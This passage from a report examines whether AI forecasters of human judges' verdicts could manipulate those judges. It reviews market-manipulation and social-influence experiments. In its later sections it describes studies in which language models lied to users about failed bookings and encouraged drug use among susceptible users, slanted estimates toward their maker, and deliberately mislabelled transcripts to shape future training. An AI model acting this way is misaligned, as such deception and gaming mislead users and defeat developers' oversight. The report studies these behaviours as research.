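| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, and people suspected them | 68% | 58% |

When there were no manipulators, managers followed the highest price less often under suspicion, even though it was no worse a guide. Always following the highest price would have earned them an average of 374 points, but their actual votes were worth only 237.

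With real manipulators, following the highest price was still worthwhile. A policy with probability p of being right is worth 800p − 400 points on average, which exceeds the status quo's 100 points when p is above 0.625. Even in the worst case, the highest price was right more often than that. Many managers voted against it anyway, and their votes earned less than 100 points on average. The manipulators earned 605 to 667 points on average, compared with the 250 that Choo and colleagues estimate they would have earned by doing nothing.

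A foundation that warns its staff about manipulation might therefore lead them to make worse decisions with the same forecasts. It would do better to publish how often its past prices matched the panel's verdicts, so that staff know how much to trust the prices.

### Large traders in a simulation

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with 100 ordinary traders, who keep receiving imperfect information about the true value, and one very large trader, who overvalues the asset by ten points and never learns. The large trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions and doesn't show how real traders behave.

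They also derived a simple formula for the error once the price has settled:

price error = large trader's share of the money × large trader's own error

A trader with 40% of the money who is wrong by ten points therefore moves the price by four points. But 40% isn't a safe limit in general. By the same formula, a trader with only 10% of the money could move the price by five points by acting as if a proposal with an expected score of 0.5 were certain to score 1.

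Well-informed traders made more money when the large trader was present, as the subsidy argument implies, but they did not remove the error. Smart and colleagues also let the ordinary traders follow the market price instead of relying on their own information. A little of this herding hardly changed how fast the price recovered, but very strong herding slowed the recovery and made the price swing back and forth.

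### Why the results differ

The experiments' results may differ because it was easier in some markets than in others for traders to know that a price was wrong. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that racetrack bettors see similar races every day and may broadly agree on what the odds should be. In the 2006 laboratory markets, everyone knew which way the manipulators would push. On Manifold, a trader who saw a five-point jump could not tell whether somebody had learned something, though having a Metaculus estimate to compare with the price seems to have helped.

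The number of traders matters because each one has limited money and dislikes risk. Someone who thinks a price is five points too high will bet against it, but usually not enough to correct it alone. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 traders with differing opinions reversed about 40% of a push, and 61 traders reversed 82%.

How long a manipulator can keep pushing a price depends on what they stand to gain outside the market. Someone who only wants trading profits will stop when they lose money. Deck's manipulators had no such reason to stop, and neither does an applicant who would accept losing $500 in the market to win a $50,000 grant. Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet per market, so their results may understate what a persistent manipulator could do.

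Markets on human verdicts are likely to be weak on all of these counts. A foundation with 100 proposals needs 100 markets. If 200 traders each follow five proposals, the average market has ten traders, which was the minimum for Rasooly and Rozzi's sample. Polls and rival markets rarely cover a grant panel's private opinion, so traders have little to compare the price with. They also have good reason not to bet against a sudden rise, since it might come from someone who knows a panellist.

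Spot checks make the problem worse. If the foundation judges one proposal in ten and refunds the trades on the rest, the average reward for correcting a five-point push falls from $5 to 50 cents, and the manipulator's expected loss falls by the same amount. The client can still win a grant on the pushed price if the panel never judges the proposal.

The foundation could make each market harder to move by giving the program a larger stock of tokens. With 10,000 of each kind, the same push would require about $1,055 and the reward for correcting it would be ten times as large. But the foundation would have to set aside $10,000 for each proposal, or $1 million for all 100.

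### What AI traders might change

The participants in the laboratory and at the racetrack were human, but much of the trading on Manifold was already done by automated programs that looked for mispriced markets, and the effects of the pushes on prices still lasted. An AI agent that can read a proposal for a few cents might profit from even a 50-cent reward, which would make the subsidy argument much stronger.

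An agent that mostly copies the market price would help a manipulated price persist. When every trader in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations adopted the current price as their belief, the effect of a push on the price did not fade at all. A foundation's market could have hundreds of AI traders and still be easy to manipulate if they all took their estimates from the price.

None of these experiments let traders change the outcome they were betting on, as a forecaster with access to the judges might. Pushing the price could itself change a panel's verdict if the panel sees the price. For example, if a manipulator raises the token from 50 to 60 cents and the panel then moves its score 30% of the way towards that price, the expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.53, and the manipulator's expected loss falls from about $21 to $8. Other traders then have less to gain by correcting the price, because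 the expected score is closer to it.

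## Experiments on judges exposed to forecasts and AI advice

The 30% pull in that example was an assumption, but psychologists have measured such pulls since the 1970s. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65. A difference of 55 points on the wheel moved the median answer by 20 points, a pull of about 36%.

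The wheel contained no information, so it could pull people's guesses toward its number but not make them more accurate. A grant panel that has read a proposal would probably shift its judgments less than people guessing about the United Nations did. But a panellist has more reason to follow a forecast than a wheel, because the forecast might be right.

### Songs and comments with false ratings

A false number can also become true if enough people react to it. Salganik and Watts ran an online music market where 12,207 people listened to songs by unknown bands and downloaded the ones they wanted (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). Participants could see how popular each song was with earlier visitors. At one point the researchers reversed the true ranking, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and then let new downloads accumulate.

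For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, so the market did not settle on the inverted ranking. But popularity matched the songs' appeal less closely than before, and people downloaded fewer songs in total.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a recovery like this can happen. Some people ignore the ranking and choose the better song. Their choices narrow the false gap between the songs, which gives the next people less reason to follow the ranking, until the better song leads. This requires many people to choose one after another while the ranking updates. If a grant panel scores ten proposals once, with every judge seeing the same forecast, there are no later judges to correct the forecast's effect on the scores.

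A much smaller influence, such as a single vote, can also have a lasting effect. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) experimented on a news-discussion site that works much like Reddit, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an up vote, a down vote or no added vote. The up vote made readers 32% more likely to add their own and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. When a comment received a random down vote, readers tended to vote it back up.

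The 32% is a relative increase, and most readers of a comment do not vote. If 5% of readers would have voted up anyway, the extra vote raises that to 6.6%, a small change for any one judge. The effect on the final rating was large because each new vote influenced the readers after it. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, calls this path dependence. A jury that can see its own running score would have the same problem, since the first juror's score would count in the average and also influence the other jurors' scores.

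If panels behave like these readers, an inflated forecast would be more dangerous than a deflated one, because judges would correct only the deflated one. But nobody has established that panels behave this way. The readers were ordinary visitors reacting to a stranger's vote, and they may have felt that a down vote was unfair to the commenter. A panellist who sees a low forecast for a grant proposal may instead think that the forecaster noticed a flaw.

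### Forecasts that keep people from voting

Forecasts can change the result of a vote by affecting who takes part, even if nobody's opinion changes. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes studied this in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), using forecasts of American elections. News organisations used to report mainly the share of the vote each candidate was expected to get. Many now report each candidate's chance of winning, which is usually a much more extreme number. For example, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote, with a margin of error of six points, has about a 95% chance of winning if polling errors follow a normal curve.

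In a survey experiment with 4,151 respondents, Westwood and colleagues presented similar election forecasts as either a chance of winning or a share of the vote. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win. About one in ten confused it with a share of the vote, so they would have read a 95% chance of winning as a prediction that the leader would get 95% of the vote.

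The researchers then had people play a game that simulated elections. Players voted less often as the forecast chance of winning moved away from 50%, while projections of vote share had no detectable effect. An old model of turnout by the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook explains why. A person votes if

P × B + D > C

where P is the perceived chance that their vote will decide the result, B is the benefit to them of winning, D is their sense of duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast of 95% lowers P and leaves the other terms alone, so people with a weak sense of duty stay at home.

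How much this matters in real elections is uncertain. In American surveys, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Westwood and colleagues also cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls, though an exit poll is more conclusive than a forecast. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, they acknowledged that they could not say whether forecasts decided the 2016 presidential election.

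The same reasoning applies to a community that votes on grants. Members who see that a proposal has a 95% chance of approval may not bother to read it, and the verdict will then come from the few who do. An appointed panel whose members must all score every proposal avoids this, although they may still not read carefully. The foundation could also display an expected score instead of a chance of approval, since that format was less influential, at least in the voting game.

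Other forecasters also react to published forecasts. On election night in 2018, a fault in the live forecast by the website FiveThirtyEight briefly raised the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives to 60%. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting site PredictIt moved above 50% at the same time, and that US government bond yields briefly rose. A foundation that compared a market price with a published forecast that night would have found two wrong figures that roughly agreed.

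### An adviser that took sides by coin flip

An AI agent that helps a judge can supply reasons as well as a number. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment on how much this influences experts. Fifty data analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and data analysis, to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue a farm advisory service.

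*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions in the task on which competent analysts could reasonably disagree. Analysts had to decide whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two standard methods to use to compare farms, whether to assess all the members or only the enrolled farms, and whether to give large farms more weight. Each choice could shift the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). The cooperative's board wanted an improvement of about 3% to 4%, so these choices could easily determine the recommendation.

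For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received a hidden instruction to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew they were working with an AI agent, but not that it had an assigned position.

Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The table shows the four effects the researchers preregistered as their main questions.

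| What the agent's position affected | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of option on the analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching sides after taking a position | 53 points | below 0.001 |

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet, so the agent more often supplied an opinion than changed one. When an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. The 53-point effect implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them.

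The effect on the final recommendation understates the agent's influence, because the agent had already influenced the analysis behind it. That effect was modest and fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But in an exploratory calculation, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the choices between expanding and discontinuing the service from the coin flips on the four earlier decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. A forecaster who helps a panel decide what to measure may therefore be able to influence its verdict without recommending one.

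When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent had been assigned its position. Interviewing jurors after a vote would be a poor way to find out whether an AI agent had influenced them.

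The study has several limits. It used one task with artificial data, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. The analysts were experienced with the statistical methods but new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. A panel of specialists judging work in their own field might have firmer opinions. The experiment ended with the questions that followed the task, so it did not measure how long the influence lasted. The duration matters little if a juror submits a score the same afternoon, but it would matter to a forecaster who hoped to change a panel's general standards.

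### How steep the response is

These results make it possible to estimate the slope b in the response q(p) = a + bp, at least for an adviser. Let p be 1 when the agent argues for an option and 0 when it argues for the alternative. Analysts were 72 points more likely to choose the option in the first case, so b is 0.72. They followed the agent 86% of the time, so treating the two options alike gives

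q(p) = 0.14 + 0.72p

This slope is well above 0.5, the value beyond which the best report is 0 or 1. The forecaster's expected loss is 0.14 at either extreme and 0.25 at the fixed point, where it reports 0.5 and gives balanced advice. A forecaster that pays $100 times its loss would save an average of $11 per decision by picking a side, even at random, then arguing for it and betting on it.

The experiment tested only the two extremes, so the straight line between them is an assumption. The comparison does not depend on that assumption, because a report of 0.5 always has a Brier loss of 0.25. More importantly, the slope describes how judges respond to an hour of advice, not to a published forecast. It therefore applies to a forecaster that also assists the judges, even if they never see its forecast. A published forecast without any arguments would probably have less effect.

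The smaller effect on the final recommendation gives a slope of 0.17. In the earlier example of a panel with a fixed point of 0.4, the best report is then 0.374, about two percentage points below the resulting chance of approval. Distortion of this size would rarely matter. Whether influence is a serious problem for scoring rules therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster advises judges throughout their work or only at the end.

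A forecaster's record could also depend more on its influence over the judges than on its knowledge of them. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent that bet on its own advice would have been right 86% of the time while knowing nothing about the analysts. The best model in *TASTE*, which had no influence, was right 60% of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a foundation that saw only these two success rates would wrongly hire the agent that owed its record to influence.

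The financial incentive is also large. Suppose a trader holds 1,000 tokens that each pay $1 if a judge chooses a certain option. Advice that raises the chance of that choice from 50% to 86% increases the tokens' expected value by $360.

Sharing an adviser also makes judges agree more often. If two judges each follow the same adviser 86% of the time, and otherwise decide independently, they agree about 76% of the time, even if the adviser's choice is decided by a coin flip. Even without hidden instructions, an agent's ordinary preferences could push many judges in the same direction. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

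### More accurate or only more agreeable

Anthropic's experiment suggests that an adviser can improve judges' work while biasing their verdicts. Eleven further analysts chose to do the task without AI. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that serious errors of method or coding appeared in 55% of their analyses but only 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The 11 analysts may have differed from the others in skill or care, but the gap in errors is large enough to suggest that the agent prevented some mistakes. Its advice on the four disputed decisions was random, so its influence there could not have made the analyses more accurate.

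When a task has known answers, researchers can measure the effect of correct and incorrect advice separately. In a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, 416 people checked AI outputs for false statements, bias and unsafe actions. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports that participants were right 62.5% of the time on their own, 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another. These overall differences were small, but people did better with help when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, they caught 36.7% of the mistakes on their own and 20.6% with assistance.

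A forecaster that could choose when to mislead could give good advice on most proposals and bad advice on the few on which it had large bets. A foundation that measured only overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was harmless.

An experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tested AI advisers designed to mislead people. Its 233 participants rated options for ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had one option designed to be the best. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes three kinds of adviser: one that was neutral, one secretly designed to promote a worse option, and one designed to do the same using established persuasion tactics.

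The misleading advisers raised the preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet 76% to 87% of participants called these advisers helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral adviser. The participants were not experts and did not know the advisers had a hidden aim. Jurors' satisfaction ratings would therefore give little warning of a forecaster that was manipulating them.

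Advice also affects people who would otherwise have declined to judge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say “I don't know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that access to the advice reduced "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and correct answers from 27% to 9%. It made no difference whether people asked for the advice or it just appeared on the screen.

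The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about normal use, where AI advice is often right. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more relevant to a jury, because uncertain jurors who accept a suggested score instead of abstaining add votes for the adviser's opinion. Participants' confidence also nearly doubled, so weighting jurors by confidence would make this worse.

### Warnings, expertise and pay

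Warning judges about the risk is the easiest remedy, but it does not seem to work well. An experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2026 gave more than 2,500 people an AI writing assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side of a social or political issue. Their stated attitudes then moved towards that side, and warning some of them about the bias did not reduce the effect. The participants were ordinary people, surveyed right after they finished writing. The questions had no correct answer, so the experiment measured agreement with the AI, not accuracy.

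According to IT之家, research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change how far the analysts in Anthropic's experiment followed the agent. These results suggest that experts should worry about AI's influence even if they trust their own vigilance. For example, *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an accomplished neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active".

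Another experiment seems to contradict this. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but completed less of the test.

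This is probably because experts can spot an invalid solution, but checking for mistakes doesn't stop advice from swaying their choice between valid ones. Both options in Anthropic's experiment were valid, so a careful review would have found nothing wrong with either. Most disputes over grants are also between valid options. An expert panellist may catch an agent that misstates an applicant's results, but still adopt its view that novelty should count for more than feasibility.

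Screening the agent's messages for manipulative language has a similar weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and people's ability to decide for themselves. In 2026 they tested AI manipulation on more than 10,000 members of the public in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. A model instructed to manipulate could change both beliefs and behaviour, though the effects differed by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's minds. This is a problem for current safety testing because, as the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* explains, the most common tests of AI influence are automated and concentrate on the model's behaviour.

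Anthropic's agent would have passed such a screen because it told the truth. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the analysts rarely made it do so. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Paying for accuracy helped somewhat in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. When participants earned money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones, they followed the AI less, answered more accurately and said "I don't know" more often, although they still said it far less often than people without access to the AI. A foundation can't copy this directly, because it has no correct scores to pay for. If it paid panellists for agreeing with one another, they could easily earn the money by following a shared adviser.

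Researchers at Anthropic suggest that agents should present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's opinion before giving their own. Asking first might help only a little if the judge can still revise their opinion, because an analyst who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

A foundation could avoid this problem by having each panellist submit a sealed score before seeing any forecast or advice, and settling all bets on that score. Panellists could then revise their scores, and the foundation could award grants based on the revised ones. Forecasters couldn't improve their bets by advising the panel, and the panel would keep whatever benefit the advice provides. However, the forecasters would be learning to predict the panel's first impressions, which may be worse than its considered opinions.

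The foundation could also test its own panel as Anthropic did, by randomly choosing which side an assistant argues for. If the effect were as large as it was on the analytical decisions, about eight verdicts on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting it. For an effect of 17 points, like the one on the final recommendation, the same chance would require about 130 verdicts on each side.

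## Evidence on whether AI agents steer outcomes to suit their scores

Anthropic's agent was following a hidden instruction when it took sides. The experiment showed how far an agent can sway experts, but not whether a forecasting agent would try to sway them on its own to improve its score. A direct test would give an agent a stake in its forecast of a human judge's verdict, and a chance to influence that judge. Researchers have tested parts of this setup, mostly in simulations.

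### Forecasters that learned to steer

The most direct evidence comes from Hudson, who trained small neural networks to test the joint-scoring theorem. In each round, a simulated decision-maker chose among eight actions, each of which could lead to any of eight outcomes. The forecaster received eight numbers describing the situation and predicted the chance of each outcome under every action. The decision-maker usually chose an action that looked good in the forecasts, and the forecaster's score depended only on its prediction for that action.

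Training changes a network in small steps that lower its expected loss. Suppose the decision-maker takes action a with probability D, and the forecaster's expected loss for that action is L. The total expected loss is D × L, added up over all the actions. A small change in the forecasts changes each action's contribution by

D × (change in L) + L × (change in D)

The forecaster can lower the first term by predicting better, and the second by moving the decision-maker towards actions that are easier to predict. In the earlier choice between two proposals, honest forecasts have expected Brier losses of 0.25 and about 0.19. Suppose the foundation is equally likely to send either one to its panel. If the forecaster raises the probability that the foundation picks the second from 50% to 60%, the forecaster's expected loss falls by about 0.006, although it has learned nothing about either proposal.

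Hudson kept both terms in the training. The forecasters became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, more so than under any other method tested. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The errors were self-reinforcing because a forecaster that was badly wrong about an action could lower its loss by making sure the decision-maker didn't take it, and training discouraged any correction that would make the action more attractive.

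Hudson then scored each forecaster on the difference between its loss and a copy's loss. If the copy makes identical forecasts, this difference is zero for every action, so the second term disappears and only the reward for accuracy remains. These forecasters kept improving on all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving too. The method worked about as well when the two copies made slightly different forecasts.

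In another experiment, Hudson started with forecasters that had already learned to steer. Removing the second term and competition with an identical copy each reduced the steering. Competition between slightly different copies reduced it faster and further than removing the term. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate copy gains when the decision-maker takes the action the copies disagree about. The main findings held with a different scoring rule, other ways of choosing actions, more than two copies, and forecasters first trained on historical data.

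Hudson's study is good evidence that training can produce steering when it rewards steering, but not that ordinary training does so. Hudson deliberately rewarded steering, and a model trained only to predict past verdicts would not receive that reward. The forecasters could also change only which action the decision-maker took, not what followed from it. That is more like influencing which proposals reach a panel than lobbying the panel.

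### Selection and user feedback

Hudson lists several ways a forecaster might learn to steer outcomes without such a reward. One is selection, where a developer keeps the models that score best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had tested this with two very simple tasks in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*.

In one task, a program predicted two random numbers that each averaged 0, so the best forecast for both was 0. But if the program forecast more than 0.5 for one, the other became easier to predict in the next round. In the other task, a program played a game against its own previous move. An uncooperative move raised its score by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a full point in the next. The researchers wanted programs that considered only the current round, and ordinary training almost always produced them.

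Krueger and colleagues then trained many programs at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups often learned to accept a worse score now for an easier round later, even though the scoring had not changed. A foundation that drops its least accurate forecasters every year and runs more copies of the most accurate would apply the same kind of pressure. Selection wasn't the only cause. A common learning method used without selection made the same trade 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because it attributed the benefit of its previous move to its current one.

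The researchers also simulated a news site where recommendations changed readers' interests and affected which readers came back. Selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers more. The extra change appeared only when recommenders were right more than 60% of the time, so testing weak forecasters might make selection wrongly appear safe. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by moving programs between copies of the task, so that the benefit of each program's influence went to the program that took its place. This worked in the two simple tasks but not on the news site.

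Much of the later research has sought algorithms that work well when predictions change the data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as the field's aim. This research does not establish how often models learn to steer people.

Work on language models is more directly relevant, because developers often train these models on people's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user who could not see that the booking system had failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

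The model also learned whom to manipulate. In conversations resembling therapy, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users susceptible. Those users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise them and encourage such behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. A foundation that tested a forecaster on a few typical panellists could similarly miss its effect on an unusually suggestible one.

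Filtering the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, when another AI model removed harmful conversations from the data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

No real users took part, and the model was maximising approval, not the accuracy of a forecast. A separate 2024 study did use human evaluators and, according to Williams and colleagues, found that training on people's ratings can lead models to mislead them about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect paid evaluators to be harder to target than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular one. But a forecaster that can see a judge's history, as in the Kleros film trial, could also use it to work out how to persuade that judge.

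### A forecast that depends on the company named

An AI forecaster may favour one outcome even if nobody has given it a stake. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years. The user mentioned thinking of investing in an AI company, and the researchers varied which one. They collected 1,000 answers from each model for every combination of six companies and three question wordings.

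The table shows how many percentage points a model's average forecast changed when the user named the model's own maker instead of one of the other five companies. A negative number favours the maker, because it means the model forecast a lower chance of a crash.

| Model | Plain wording | Formal wording | Casual wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | −8.1 | −6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
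| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.5 |

All three Claude models favoured Anthropic, although Opus 4.6 did so in only two of the wordings. The two GPT models showed no consistent preference, and Gemini was slightly harder on Google.

A model might have taken the question to be about the named company's own prospects, in which case the name should affect the answer. To rule this out, Betley and colleagues also asked whether any company would reach artificial general intelligence through language models by 2035. In this question, a company appeared only as a tag on a critic's social media post. Opus 4.7 gave a probability about three points higher when the tag named Anthropic, and Opus 4.8 behaved similarly.

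Users would have had trouble noticing the bias. When asked about the bubble, the Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest, but they rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimates. With the tagged post, they mostly didn't mention the conflict.

A scoring rule would do little to discourage a bias of this size, because moving an honest forecast by 6.5 points costs a forecaster only about 4 cents on average in the foundation's scheme. If approval and rejection are about equally likely, the foundation would need about 460 verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting such a bias. It could find the bias much more easily, and without using any of the panel's time, by copying the researchers' method and giving the forecaster the same proposal many times under different applicants' names.

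Models showed much larger biases when their estimates had consequences. Betley and colleagues asked models for quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In the prompt, the user said the estimate would settle a bet with a friend, which would send money to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers set the threshold at each model's median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did 58% of the time.

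Claude models often kept revising an estimate until it crossed the threshold, while repeating that they were ignoring the bet. In one example with a threshold of 40 million, Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally answered 36 million. Some other models openly reasoned that they should help the good cause.

Some of the bias may have been sycophancy, since the user presumably wanted the good cause to win. In a variant where the answer decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, but less strongly. This suggests that sycophancy explains some of the bias but not all of it. Either explanation would be a problem for a foundation, because a forecaster might overrate proposals that seem good for the world or that the foundation seems to like.

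Bias can also affect the material a judge reads. Betley and colleagues had a user ask for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. When the new job was at Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make dull jobs more interesting, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. An agent that prepared reading for a panel could slant it in the same way without making a false statement.

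An AI agent may bias even a random draw. When asked to choose between two leisure activities at random, GPT-5.5 tended to pick the one it had rated more highly elsewhere. Giving it a clock as a source of random numbers reduced this bias but did not remove it, because the model often read the time before deciding which activity the number stood for. A virtual coin removed most of the bias. A foundation should therefore use ordinary software to pick proposals for a spot check.

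These experiments do not show that one developer's models are worse than another's, because Betley and colleagues designed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models, and a model that showed no bias may have had no preference about the result. Although the experiments show that a forecast can serve an interest nobody assigned to the model, they do not show that a model will act to make its forecast come true, because none of the models could affect whether the bubble burst.

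### Labels chosen for their consequences

In one of Anthropic's simulations, AI models gave wrong evaluations to change what would happen later. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 18 transcripts in which an AI agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments designed to distress AI systems, and others involved mass surveillance. The label was supposed to record only whether the agent had followed its instructions, so the correct answer was always "non-compliant".

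The researchers varied what they told the models about how the labels would be used. In one version, developers would train future models to avoid behaviour labelled "non-compliant", so an honest label would discourage such refusals. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74% of the time. In the reversed version, developers would discourage behaviour labelled "compliant", and the error rates fell to 17% and 3%. The transcripts and correct labels were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

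The models sometimes stated this explicitly in their written reasoning. In one case, Mythos Preview acknowledged that the literal answer was "non-compliant", noted that this label would train future models not to refuse, and then answered "compliant".

Lynch and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a stricter definition that counted even ethical refusals as non-compliance. It cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 7%, but the model then mostly declined to give a usable label. The other kept the original definition and added an explicit option to decline. The Claude models usually took this option, but they still gave wrong labels in 4% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. A model that gives a wrong label when it could have declined is probably trying to affect the result.

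Some agents also mislabelled behaviour in longer tasks. Lynch and colleagues had AI agents test another model over a whole conversation and then label its behaviour. When an honest label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 agents gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents in seven of ten and GPT-5.4 agents in none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 runs produced a wrong label.

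These rates don't show how often models would mislabel ordinary material, because the researchers went looking for failures and chose transcripts about issues on which Claude models tend to have strong preferences. Models from other companies had error rates of 1% to 14% in the first test, but they might do worse on subjects where their own preferences are stronger. The agents were also acting as judges rather than predicting a judge's verdict, and they gained no score from the wrong label. The result is still relevant to distilled judgment, because a forecaster told that its forecast will replace a verdict may report the verdict it prefers. The foundation therefore has some reason not to tell the forecaster how each forecast will be used.

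Agents have also shown an interest in scoring outside experiments designed to find it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the AI evaluation group METR and Redwood Research found agents trying to trick the scorer in an OpenAI security test. However, these agents were not forecasting a human verdict.

### The missing experiment

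No published experiment appears to combine a forecast, a stake, a human judge and an opportunity to influence that judge.

| Evidence | Forecast | Stake | Human judge | Opportunity to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson | Yes | Accuracy score | Simulated | Yes, over which action was taken |
| Krueger and colleagues | In some tasks | Accuracy or points | No | Yes, over later rounds |
| Williams and colleagues | No | Approval ratings | Simulated | Yes |
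| The 2024 study with human evaluators | No | Approval ratings | Yes | Yes |
| Betley and colleagues, AI bubble | Yes | None | No | No |
| Lynch and colleagues, labels | No | None | No, the AI was the judge | Yes, over later training |
| Anthropic's experiment with analysts | No | None | Yes | Yes, under instruction |

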